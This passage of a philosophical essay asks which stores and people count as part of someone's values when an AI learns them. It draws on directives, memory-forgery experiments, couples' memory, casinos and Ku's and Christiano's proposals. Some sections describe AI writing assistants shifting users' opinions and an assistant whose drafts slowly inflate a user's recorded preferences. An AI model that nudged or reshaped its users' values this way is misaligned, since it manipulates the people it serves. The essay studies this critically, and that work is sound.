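A real directive can also be unclear about when it applies. In 2016, a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Her directive asked for euthanasia when she thought the time was right, but by then she could not give a consistent answer. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and her family held her when she stirred during the procedure. The courts cleared the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer confirm it.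 But this directive left the decision to the woman's later judgement, which others could not learn by reading it.

### Predicting a patient from her emails

Most patients leave no directive that fits their situation, so doctors ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that tested such guesses and found that relatives and other representatives were right 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from the wishes of people with a similar age, sex and background.

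The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared this with finding someone liable in court on bare statistics. If 80 per cent of women like her would refuse a ventilator, that figure may predict her choice well, but it isn't about her in the way that something she once said would be. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalized* predictor in 2024, partly to meet this objection. They suggested training a language model on the patient's own emails, messages, blog posts and past treatment choices, then asking it what she would choose now.

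The emails in this proposal are only evidence of her values. Deleting them all would make the predictor less accurate, but it would not change her values. The predictor is not part of her either, because she does not consult it.

Critics of the proposal answered that respecting someone's autonomy requires more than guessing right. A patient who chooses has reasons and takes responsibility for her choice, whereas a predictor can match her choice without having those reasons. They also worried about privacy and whether everyday messages reveal much about a person's wishes for end-of-life care. People write to employers, friends and followers to make an impression, and few discuss treatments such as ventilators. Earp and colleagues could reply that relatives have the same difficulties and guess wrong about a third of the time. That reply is good if the aim is to help doctors when nothing better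 is available.

It is less convincing if the aim is value extraction. A model trained on a woman's writing learns what she would probably write, including her politeness, her exaggerations and the opinions she held to please people. Ku wants the standards she would use to criticise some of these. A predictor could help an AI guess those standards, but a perfect imitation of her prose would not show that the AI had guessed correctly.

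### When someone else writes in the notebook

Old emails are evidence of a woman's values only if she wrote them. Authorship might matter even more for Otto's notebook, because he acts on what he reads. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he would believe an entry that someone else had secretly added. If believing something requires having consciously endorsed it in the past, he doesn't believe the forged entry until he reads it. Without that requirement, someone could change his beliefs by writing in the notebook while he sleeps.

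*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested how people respond to this kind of forgery. In the first experiment, 72 students heard lists of about 20 words and typed them into a file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. Afterwards, they could use the file to write the words down. On the fourth list, the researchers secretly added a word during the counting, and all 72 students wrote it down.

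However, when the researchers asked the students how confident they were that each word had really been on the list, 19 of the 72 gave the planted word no chance. Otto's walking to 53rd Street would likewise be imperfect evidence that he believed the museum was there. Average confidence in the planted word was 79 per cent when it was in the middle of the list and 46 per cent when it was at the top. When the researchers told the students that a word might have been added, 28 per cent of the "middle" group and 53 per cent of the "top" group could identify it.

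In the third experiment, 120 students judged the words one at a time with the file in front of them, and about 78 per cent accepted the planted word. Later, without the file, nearly half of them still thought they had heard the word, while they accepted only 4 per cent of other new words. In the second experiment, 60 per cent of the 40 students misremembered the planted word in this way.

Warning people that their notes have been altered makes them somewhat better at spotting the next change. In *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022) told 32 students that someone had just altered their list, then altered the next one. Acceptance of the planted word fell from 94 to 72 per cent, while the students still accepted all the genuine words used for comparison. Most students therefore still accepted a planted word,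 even though they had just learned about the earlier change.

An experiment by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg suggests that people often guard their values no more carefully than these lists of unrelated words. In 2012, they asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A hidden slip of paper then swapped two of the statements for their opposites, so that each person's ratings of those two expressed the reverse of what they had meant. Asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed ones, and many argued fluently for it. Later work by the same group found that false feedback about political answers could still affect people's views a week afterwards.

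Some participants may have had no firm view to begin with, but the results are still a serious warning for anyone who would put written standards inside the boundary. A forger might add "I never want to see my daughter again" to Otto's notebook. If the notebook is a component and past endorsement is unnecessary, an investigator who reads the larger system will find this sentence among Otto's standards. If the notebook is an input, the investigator can ask how Otto would judge the sentence by the standards in his head, and might find that he would be horrified. Drawing the boundary around the brain doesn't protect Otto once he has read and absorbed the forgery, so the investigator also needs to know who wrote each entry and when.

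We can often sort stores by asking what would happen if someone erased or altered them.

| Store | If someone erases it | If someone forges an entry | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping list | The man forgets the cardamom but would still like it | He buys the wrong thing | Input |
| Rules that a woman follows without question | She loses a standard she lived by | She may adopt the forged rule | Closest to a component |
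| Diary in the attic | Her choices stay the same | Her choices stay the same, but it misleads the investigator | Evidence of values |
| Margo's directive | Her doctors lose her instruction | Her doctors may treat her against her earlier wishes | Evidence of her earlier values; input to her doctors |
| Emails that train a predictor | The predictor gets worse | The predictor gets worse | Evidence of values |

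### Assistants that remember and draft

An AI assistant's stored notes can include entries the user didn't write, even if nobody has tampered with them. Many assistants save facts about their users, bring them up in later conversations and draft messages for them. If the user typed "allergic to nuts" and can inspect the note, it is much like a line in Otto's notebook. But the assistant might also infer "prefers to avoid conflict" from a few emails, and the user may never have thought that, let alone endorsed it.

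Clark sees AI systems as the latest step in an old human practice. In a 2025 article, he argued that it is in our basic nature to build thinking systems that combine the brain with outside resources, and that we should judge AI with this in mind. But in an interview for Frankel (2025), *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, he recommends thinking about a subject before asking an AI about it, and treating the AI "like a colleague that sometimes has great ideas" and is sometimes completely wrong. This is good advice, but it means trusting an AI less than we trust our own memory.

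Margondai and colleagues argue that a language model used well fails Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement. Language models make confident mistakes, so a sensible user checks what they produce and consults them as an outside source. *Reclaim your extended mind*, a blog post by someone who works with AI agents every day, argues instead that the agents fit the conditions almost perfectly, because they are always available and the writer tends to trust them.

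Both can be right about different users, which is a problem if automatic endorsement is used to draw the boundary. The assistant would fall inside the boundary of a careless user who accepts every draft, but outside that of a careful one. It would then count as part of a person just when it was most likely to have replaced her judgement. Automatic endorsement may be a fair test of whether someone relies on a store of information as they rely on memory, but it is a bad test of whether the contents express their values.

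Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that we should model AI as part of the self. They point out that AI systems increasingly affect what people notice and how they frame a choice before they begin to deliberate. People may also come to see AI-generated preferences and ways of reasoning as part of who they are. If so, building AI that merely obeys a separate human is the wrong goal, and safety has to come from designing how the person and the AI regulate each other.

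The influence Gutoreva and colleagues describe may well be real, but influence doesn't make something part of a person. Tennis players constantly change each other's decisions and remain separate people. The proposed division of labour also points towards a narrower boundary, because human beings would keep responsibility for setting goals and making value judgements while the AI finds patterns and explores possibilities. An investigator should then look for the partnership's values on the human side. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the connection by how much information the person's decisions and the AI's share over time. That number would be equally high whether the assistant had learned a woman's wishes perfectly or she had given up having any wishes of her own.

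Drafting raises a further difficulty, because a person's intention may form while the AI is writing. A man asks for a reply to an invitation, sees a warm acceptance on the screen and finds that he wants to go. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for creative work that a person neither directs wholly from within nor simply hands over to a tool. The word fits this case, but an investigator can't use it to determine whether the man wanted to go before he saw the draft. The sent message doesn't help either, because it would look the same in both cases.

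### Opinions that arrive by autocomplete

The newest experiments show that AI writing suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social questions. Some had an AI assistant that suggested sentence endings favouring one side. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had moved towards that side. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The suggestions also shifted opinions more than similar arguments presented as plain text.

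According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, views shifted even among people who ignored the suggestions, so checking which suggestions a user accepted would not be enough to measure the influence. Warnings before or after the writing did not help, although a warning did help Pereira's students with their word lists. Perhaps people can check a list against their memory of the words but have nothing similar to check a half-formed opinion against. People were surveyed right after writing, so the experiments don't show how long the new opinions last.

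In other experiments, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images in a simulated medical task with advice from a biased AI, then kept making the same mistakes without it. The experiments tested judgement, not values, but this kind of after-effect would matter most, because an investigator who switched off the assistant before examining the user would still find its influence.

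### The record the AI wrote itself

An AI that learns from its user's messages may be learning partly from its own drafts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Their first answers leaned slightly towards sad. An AI that learned from such answers leaned further towards sad, and people who then saw the AI's answers became more biased. They changed their minds about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed.

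The same loop could affect a record of someone's values. Suppose a man wants to give £50 a month to charity, and his assistant's record says so. Each month the assistant drafts a pledge for £10 more than the figure in its record. The man edits the draft most of the way back to what he wants, and the assistant saves the final amount as his new preference. Let v be what he wants to give, m the figure in the record and x the amount he pledges, and suppose that

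x = 0.7v + 0.3(m + 10).

If his wishes don't change, the record settles where x = m, which is v + 4.29, or about £54. The assistant slightly overstates his generosity, but the error stops growing because he keeps correcting it.

Now suppose that each pledge also moves the amount he wants to give a tenth of the way towards what he has just pledged. The recorded amount no longer settles. After 100 pledges he wants to give about £91 and the recorded amount is about £95, so the gap is still under £4. An investigator who checked the record by asking him would find it nearly right, and might conclude that the assistant had been learning his values accurately all along.

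The numbers are illustrative, and a real person would probably notice the change in his bank balance. But the example shows why agreement between a person and a record is weak evidence when the record has been shaping the person. Redrawing the boundary of the decision-making system doesn't solve this problem. If the system includes the assistant, its £10 push is one of the man's own tendencies, and he has caused the drift himself. He still wants to give £91 by the end if the system includes only his brain.

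To tell whether the change in his wishes was a distortion in Ku's sense, the AI would need a record of his standards from before it began drafting, or at least one that separates what he wrote unprompted from what he accepted. It could ask for his view before showing him a draft, as Clark recommends for other reasons, and save that answer separately. It could also exclude its own suggestions when estimating what he wants. These precautions would limit the loop but not end it, since what he writes unprompted next year may already reflect the drafts he read this year.

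## Deciding about other people and institutions

A waiter who remembers a regular customer's order is partly like an assistant that stores its user's wishes. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter might hold the customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and perhaps his desire for them, and that a secretary or an accountant might hold other beliefs for him. Clark and Chalmers' main condition is that he trusts these people, relies on them and can easily consult them.

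"The Extended Mind" suggests that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and perhaps some of his desires. This is more plausible for beliefs than for desires. Suppose a man can never remember what his favourite dish is called, so he asks for "the usual" and the waiter brings lamb stew. If the waiter retires, the man loses the name of the dish. But he would still enjoy the stew if another restaurant served it, so his taste for it was never in the waiter. The waiter's memory is evidence of that taste, and it becomes an input to the man's decision when the waiter names the dish.

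It is harder to say what the man wants if he has no settled tastes and always eats what the waiter recommends. The waiter then makes part of the decision, but he may recommend the fish because the kitchen bought too much of it. Unlike Otto's notebook, other people have purposes of their own, so an investigator who includes them in someone's decision-making system includes their purposes as well as their memories.

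### Couples who remember together

People depend on one another's memories. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term *transactive memory* for the shared system couples or groups use to take in, store and retrieve information. A woman may not know where the candles are, but know that her husband does. Wegner compared such couples to linked computers, each with a directory of what the others have stored.

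*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) tested this idea with 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Without talking, each pair studied 64 words or phrases from seven subjects, such as history, food and television. The researchers told some pairs which person should remember which subjects. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the two people separated and wrote down everything they could remember. The table shows how many items at least one member of the pair recalled.

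| | With own partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| No subjects assigned | 31.4 | 27.6 |
| Subjects assigned | 23.8 | 30.1 |

Couples did better than strangers when no subjects were assigned, though the difference was only just statistically significant. When the researchers told each partner which subjects to take, couples did worse than strangers, and that difference was clearer. Wegner and his co-authors think the couples already had their own way of dividing the work and kept slipping back into it. On average, partners agreed about which of them knew more in 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 3.5 expected by chance.

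The partners studied in silence and wrote their answers separately, so whatever helped or hindered them must already have been in their heads, as beliefs and habits about who remembers what. A model of the woman's brain alone would include her tendency to leave history to her boyfriend, and would lack only the historical facts she leaves him to remember.

Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, visited 39 couples aged 68 to 90 who had been married for an average of 49 years. Each person first worked alone, learning 24 words, then taking two minutes to name European countries and two minutes to name friends both partners knew. A week later, the partners did the same tasks together, with new words. The researchers compared the joint results with the partners' combined separate answers, counting duplicates once. For example, if one partner had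 named France and Spain and the other had named Spain and Italy, the couple would have had to name more than three countries to do better together.

Strangers usually fall short of this standard because they disrupt each other's recall. The long-married couples benefited from working together, most clearly on the questions about countries and friends. They had answered those two questions a week earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. Some couples gained much more than others. When the researchers retested 32 of the couples two years later, those who had worked well together still did. An earlier study of 12 couples, *We Remember, We Forget* (2011), suggested that partners do better when they cue each other and avoid corrections.

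Barnier and colleagues also cite evidence that people with Alzheimer's disease recall more about their own lives when their spouse prompts them, so a real Otto might rely on his wife more than on a notebook. According to *Ageing Together*, transactive memory theory implies that it is more accurate to treat close partners as a unit than as independent individuals. That may be true of memory, but these experiments did not test what the partners wanted, and a couple who are excellent at listing their friends together may still disagree about whom to invite to dinner.

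### Willpower with help from others

Couples also share the work of self-control. *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (Heath and Anderson, 2009) describes households where the person less likely to buy junk food does the shopping, and the person more likely to pay bills on time manages the money. Some partners give each other a "license to nag". Heath and Anderson argue that much of what looks like willpower comes from arrangements that make willpower less necessary. Deadlines often work even when everyone knows they are artificial, and many people can make themselves exercise only by joining a team.

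They explain procrastination with a model called hyperbolic discounting, in which people care less about delayed costs and benefits, and the effect of delay is strongest close to the present. In a common version, a cost A that is D days away feels like

A / (1 + kD),

where k measures the person's sensitivity to delay. Suppose k is 1. Washing the dishes tonight would cost a man 4 units of unpleasantness, and tomorrow it would cost 6 because the food will have hardened. Ten days in advance, washing them promptly feels like 4/11 = 0.36 and washing them a day late feels like 6/12 = 0.50, so he plans to do it promptly. When the night comes, washing them now feels like 4 and waiting feels like 6/2 = 3, so he waits. Now suppose his flatmate will complain tomorrow, at a cost to him of another 3 units. Waiting then feels like 9/2 = 4.5, and he washes the dishes tonight.

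In this model, the flatmate's threatened complaint is an input that changes what the man does without changing how much he dislikes washing up or how sensitive he is to delay. If the flatmate moves out and the dishes pile up, the man may still have cared about a clean kitchen all along, although an observer might conclude otherwise. Heath and Anderson call a delay procrastination only if the person has reason to expect to regret it, and regret suggests that he preferred a clean kitchen.

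Heath and Anderson apply the same reasoning to students. Procrastination is a bigger problem for university students, especially in their first two years, than for the general public, but it is a poor guide to how the same people will work elsewhere. Heath and Anderson attribute it to new students losing their parents' supervision and the routines they relied on at school. A first-year student with three overdue essays may care about her degree as much as ever, but losing these supports has damaged her ability to carry out her own chosen intentions, which Anderson (2013) calls executive autonomy in *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*.

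However, an arrangement can hold people to a choice they have good reason to abandon. Heath and Anderson cite a study of women who planned to give birth without pain relief. Most changed their minds during labour, and almost all of these returned to their original view within three months. A midwife with orders to ignore any change of mind would have enforced the view the women held before and after labour. Yet Heath and Anderson think we might well side with the view the women held during labour, when they fully appreciated the benefits of pain relief, and suspect that the longer-lasting view involved some self-deception.

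Regret is useful but not decisive evidence about what people value. If a man leaves a strict religious community and feels only relief, its rules were probably holding him to values he didn't share. If he feels guilty for years, he may still hold the community's values, or he may have kept only the habit of guilt. Someone who lives without a support like these rules for long enough may also stop caring about what it protected, in which case removing the support has changed the person's values.

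It is even harder to learn people's values from supports that nobody chose. British pubs used to stop serving early, television stations went off the air around midnight, and the buses stopped running. An investigator would find it hard to tell whether a woman who was always in bed by midnight valued sleep or just had nothing else to do. Heath and Anderson think such arrangements helped people get to bed on time, and that private agreements among friends are a fragile replacement. They admit that this argument could be used to justify paternalism.

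### Surroundings that serve someone else

Slaby (2016), in *Mind Invasion*, complains that philosophers usually imagine a person picking up a tool for their own purposes, and pay less attention to companies, armies and universities, which shape people to suit the institution. Slaby describes an intern who arrives at a large firm and finds everyone's manner strange. Her colleagues display enthusiasm, work long hours and joke with senior managers without ever disagreeing with them. A few years later, all of this comes naturally to her, and she is training the next intern. Slaby calls this mind invasion if it goes against her earlier outlook and harms her in the long run. The intern is imaginary, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

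In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett describe a narrower kind of harm and give real examples. They count something outside a person as hostile scaffolding if it changes the mental demands of a task in a way that undermines the person's interests and serves someone else's. A badly designed calendar doesn't count, because nobody gains from the mistakes it causes. Their main example is the casino, where the task is deciding whether to stop gambling.

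On old mechanical slot machines, players could watch the reels and form a fair idea of their chances. In modern machines, a random number generator picks the result, and the reels stop to match it. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 symbols, one of them a jackpot symbol, but the generator picks from 60 numbers for each reel, only one of which produces that symbol. A player would reasonably estimate the chance of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000, when it is actually 1 in 60³, or 1 in 216,000. A 1984 patent for this method says it is important that a machine "is perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it really has.

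Casinos also record individual players' bets, losses and breaks. In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned to use these records to estimate how much each player could lose before giving up. Just before that point, an employee called a "Luck Ambassador" would bring the player a voucher. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits directly to the machine.

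Kim Sterelny doubted that this kind of manipulation would be common, because many people share resources such as underground maps, and altering a map to mislead one passenger would rarely be worthwhile. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole building and profits from anyone who stays longer. They add that phones now give technology companies similar control over what users see, and detailed records of what users do.

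Clark and Chalmers set trust, reliance and accessibility as the conditions for counting another person as part of someone's mind, but a slot machine can meet all three for a gambler without serving his interests. If an investigator counted the machine and the casino's tracking system as components of the gambler, the casino's aim of prolonging play would look like one of his own preferences. If the investigator treats them as inputs, the false odds appear as a mistaken belief. A well-timed credit is harder to classify because it may work by changing the gambler's mood, which is a setting.

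### Can Ku's filter remove social pressure?

A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk raised a more general worry about social influence. The commenter said that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that their surroundings, especially the status games they play, have a big influence on those views. Some of these games may make people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. The commenter asked how Ku's algorithm would handle such people.

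Ku thought status games were not a problem for the theory, because the procedure avoids distortions and follows only the paths on which people reason correctly from their own standards. Ku saw them as a bigger problem for Paul Christiano's proposal, since a simulation of a whole person includes the person's biases. The simulated people might never overcome their moral blind spots, or strange circumstances might slowly drive them mad. The difference between the proposals is smaller than it sounds, because Ku's 2019 outline also simulates continuations of the person, though it gives less weight to those that distortions have changed.

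Ku's filter would work well for Slaby's intern. Suppose she thought before taking the job that a good career should leave time for friends, and three years later she admires colleagues who answer emails at midnight. If she acquired this attitude by copying people and enjoying their approval, the change did not come from applying her own standards, and Ku would count it as a distortion. If she instead weighed the work against her evenings and judged it worthwhile by her earlier standards, the same change would pass the filter.

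The filter is harder to apply to her upbringing. Her parents also used example and approval to teach her to value friendship, when she was too young to have any standards for judging the lesson. If every value acquired this way is a distortion, the filter will remove her love of her friends along with her admiration for midnight emails, and may leave her with no values at all. If the filter applies only after she has formed some standards, it will leave in place whatever her parents taught her. It would also leave in place another girl's belief, learned from her community, that women should obey men. If that girl later picked up doubts from friends at university, the filter might even remove the doubts as distortions.

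Ku could reply that people have many standards and can use some of them to criticise the rest. The girl may also have learned to be suspicious of any rule that mainly benefits the people who teach it, which might lead her to reject the rule about obedience. This is a good answer for anyone who was taught inconsistent standards, as most people probably were. It doesn't help someone who learned a consistent set that includes a ban on questioning elders. The views that the commenter described as frozen could belong to such a set.

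We might instead ask whether people would keep a standard if they knew how they had acquired it. But the obedient girl might keep hers, since she might be as grateful for her upbringing as the intern is for hers. Slaby recognises this difficulty, noting that the people who have to judge these influences are also products of them. He suggests asking whether a social arrangement helps people flourish or creates unhealthy dependence. That could separate lessons in friendship from lessons in obedience, but it requires a view of flourishing that the girl may not share, and Ku wanted to rely only on each person's own standards.

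An investigator can therefore use the filter to detect pressure on an adult whose standards have already formed, if they know what those standards were. The filter alone isn't enough to judge the influences that formed them. A narrower boundary doesn't solve this problem, because the effects of the girl's upbringing are now in her brain. A wider boundary would make it worse by including her elders in her decision-making system, so that their present orders could count as her own preferences.

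### Changing the institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should align AI systems and institutions with what people value at the same time. An AI that does exactly what its operator wants can still cause harm if the operator's goals are bad for everyone else. In the paper's example, a person joins a social media platform to find meaningful connection, but each successive measure captures less of that wish. The recommendation system measures engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

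Edelman and colleagues also think a ranking of options is a poor way to represent values. A woman who puts her career before her relationships may do so from ambition or because of social pressure, and her ranking is the same in both cases. Some theorists correct rankings for bias or add preferences about preferences, as Ku does with higher-order standards. Edelman and colleagues reply that these corrections depend on ideas about what counts as a real value that come from outside the theory of preferences. They want "thick" models, which record why people hold their values and limit what can count as one. These models should distinguish values from fads and addictions. They should also distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure.

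Ku also wants to make that last distinction. Thick models still face the problem of upbringing. Edelman and colleagues want these models to identify what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, but most people in the obedient girl's community might recognise obedience too. The researchers describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

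Their more useful idea for this problem is to change the source of the pressure. If a platform stops rewarding compulsive scrolling, an AI has less need to work out which of the users' habits are really their own. An alignment plan can also include institutions without treating them as parts of people. In another of their examples, political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, while a shared wish for creative, well-rounded citizens goes unexpressed. A method that examines people one at a time could still find that wish in individual parents. It would treat the school system as something that affects what parents can choose and say, without giving the system a vote.

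### Counting the same person twice

Ku's procedure ends by merging different people's rankings with a social welfare function, and including one person in another's decision-making system can distort the result. Suppose Ann and Ben have to decide whether to move to the coast. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ann supports the move at 75 and Ben at 35. If we take the average as a simple way of combining their views, the result is

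(75 + 35) / 2 = 55.

Now suppose an investigator decides that Ann relies on Ben so heavily that he makes up half of her decision-making system. Her score becomes ½ × 75 + ½ × 35 = 55. Ben still has his own score of 35, so the average is

(55 + 35) / 2 = 45.

If the move needs at least 50 to go ahead, changing the boundary reverses the decision, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind. Ben's weight rises from one half to three quarters, because he has his own half of the vote and half of Ann's. In general, if he makes up a share s of Ann's system, his weight is (1 + s)/2.

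| Boundary | Ann's score | Ben's score | Average | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 75 | 35 | 55 | 1/2 |
| Ben is half of Ann's system | 55 | 35 | 45 | 3/4 |
| Each is half of the other's system | 55 | 55 | 55 | 1/2 |

If each of them is half of the other's system, they have equal weight again, but their disagreement has disappeared. A social welfare function that gave priority to whoever liked the outcome least would count both people at 55 and leave out Ben's opposition.

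The effect grows when many people depend on the same person. If a religious leader makes up half of the decision-making system of each of nine followers, his share of the total weight among the ten of them is

(1 + 9 × ½) / 10 = 55 per cent,

which is more than all the followers have together. An AI assistant that made up half of every user's system would likewise have half the total weight, even without a vote of its own.

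Treating the couple as a single agent, as Zarncke's program might if they interacted enough, causes a different error. Suppose their friend Carl would join them at the coast and gives the move a score of 90. With one vote each, the average is (75 + 35 + 90)/3, or about 67. If the couple count as one agent with a score of 55, the average is (55 + 90)/2, or about 73. Carl's weight rises from a third to a half because he is single.

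An investigator who keeps the wide boundary can correct for the double counting by subtracting Ben's contribution from Ann's score only if they know which part of the joint system is Ben. If they know this, they can draw the boundary around Ann alone.

With the boundary there, Ben's opinion can still affect Ann's score. She might have scored the move at 85 but given it 75 because she knew he would miss his friends. She decided how much his feelings should count, and she can change her mind if she comes to think he is being unreasonable. That is a reply to anyone who could object that Ben then has more influence than she does.

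## Comparing the boundaries on one person's values

A boundary around Ann alone still includes her moods, habits and prejudices. An AI that served her would have to either treat these as part of her values or find a way to leave them out. Ku and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about which it should do.

### The reasoner or the whole person

Ku's procedure models the whole brain, but only part of what happens there has authority over the result. That part is the reasoning by which people apply their own standards. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gives authority to the whole simulated person. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano's version works roughly like this:

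1. Describe a particular person's brain mathematically, using data such as brain scans.
2. Imagine this brain in a simulated setting with an unlimited computer.
3. Let the simulated person think for as long as they like. They can make themselves a pleasant place to live and create simulated colleagues.
4. Have the real AI pursue whatever the simulated person finally decides on.

The AI can reason about how the simulation would probably turn out without having to run it, just as we can guess that most people in that position wouldn't ask for torture. Christiano does not consider this an adequate way to control AI, but describes it as the first precise goal he knew of that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences".

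Christiano's approach is attractive mainly because nobody has to settle in advance what values are, or which of a person's thoughts are reasoning and which are bias. The simulated person has unlimited time to work that out. Ku's AI starts with Ku's theory, so a mistake in the theory could affect everything the AI does.

Ku still prefers to start with a theory, and compares attempts to correct a simulated person's biases to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to a mistaken model of the planets. With so much at stake, Ku would not trust any person's morality, because even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that are obvious in hindsight. This argument also counts against Ku's own proposal to some extent, since its standards come from the same flawed people. But people's standards can be better than their opinions. For example, a slave owner who believed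 that like cases should be treated alike was violating his own standard by owning slaves.

The simulated setting could also change the person. Christiano conceded in an online discussion that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant suggested that someone alone with an unlimited computer might create an attractive companion and never work on the question.

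Christiano's approach needs a boundary too. In one version, the AI looks for the simplest program that would produce a long record of what someone typed. A participant in a related discussion asked how this would separate the person from the rest of the world. If a man's wife kept interrupting him while he typed, the program that best explained the record might include her.

Ku accepts that a theory built into an AI may be brittle and suggests several safeguards. We could check whether the theory matches what people mean by "ought", design the AI to correct a theory that starts out roughly right, and make it show its work. These would help, but the people who check the AI's work will also be biased. Both approaches rely on human judgement, though Ku uses a theory to separate reasoning from bias in advance, while Christiano leaves this to the simulated person.

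### A rational agent inside the human one

Economists have tried to make a separation like Ku's. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this which price is the mistake.

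Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred without them. In their view, these economists picture a human being as a rational agent who knows what it wants but is trapped in a psychological shell that gets in its way. But psychologists have to explain rational choices as well as irrational ones, and nobody has described the mental process by which this inner agent would form its consistent preferences.

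Their main example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may not determine how he should weigh health against pleasure. If his reasons leave the choice open, he makes no error by taking whichever food catches his eye. Removing Joe's mistakes therefore need not reveal a hidden preference.

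A defender of purification can drop the inner agent and ask only what Joe would prefer if his preferences were consistent. Consistency doesn't determine the answer, though, because he could consistently prefer either cake or fruit.

The statistician Leonard Savage's response to a puzzle about gambles shows how reflection can produce an answer that wasn't there before. The economist Maurice Allais had offered him two choices:

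| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred the first option in Situation 1 and the second in Situation 2, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided each gamble. In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the first 11 tickets matter. On those tickets, both situations offer the same choice: $500,000 on all 11, or $2,500,000 on ten of them and nothing on the other. Savage found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he changed his choice in Situation 2 and felt that he had corrected an error.

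Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this but point out that he could have changed his choice in Situation 1 instead. He made his preferences consistent by trusting his reaction to a third way of putting the question. This doesn't show that he had preferred the safer gamble in Situation 2 all along.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Their criticism applies where there is no independent way to rank the options.

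Ku can answer part of it. Ku's procedure has to find standards that help to explain what a particular brain does, so it does not assume that everyone has a perfectly rational core. Ku suspects that these standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements and principles until they fit together. But Savage could have reached more than one equilibrium. Where a person's standards leave a choice open, the ranking that Ku's procedure returns would depend partly on how it weights the simulated continuations.

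An AI may still have to act, and like a professional who chooses for a client, it may have to tidy the person's preferences first. Infante and colleagues compare this to fitting data into an economic model in which every job seeker has one home. Some people have two homes and others have none, so the economist must assign them more or less arbitrarily. Tidying can be reasonable, provided nobody mistakes the tidied preferences for what the person believed all along.

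### A retired man's house

An invented case shows how much the boundary can matter. A retired man is deciding whether to stay in his house or move to a flat. An investigator scores his support for staying from 0 to 100, and an AI will help him stay if the score is above 50 and move if it is below. He scores 55 when calm and 35 when stressed, and he is stressed on 30 per cent of days. In his diary, staying scores 80. His daughter says 30, but she doesn't make clear whether she is estimating his wishes or stating her own.

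The narrowest boundary, around the reasoning that Ku wants, has no score yet because the score depends on the man's standards. If he thinks big decisions should wait for a calm day, the score might be 55. If he thinks that when he is calm he forgets how hard the stairs are, the 35 should count for more. Christiano's simulated man would have to decide this for himself.

A boundary around the brain gives 55 if the investigator reads it on a calm day. Averaging over the man's bodily states gives

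0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 35 = 49.

If the diary is also inside the boundary and counts equally with this average, the score is

(49 + 80) / 2 = 64.5.

Including the daughter, with equal weight for all three, gives

(49 + 80 + 30) / 3 = 53.

| Boundary | Score for staying | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Calm brain | 55 | Helps him stay |
| Brain, averaged over bodily states | 49 | Helps him move |
| Brain average and diary | 64.5 | Helps him stay |
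| Brain average, diary and daughter | 53 | Helps him stay |
| Brain average and diary, after a stranger changes the entry to 20 | 34.5 | Helps him move |

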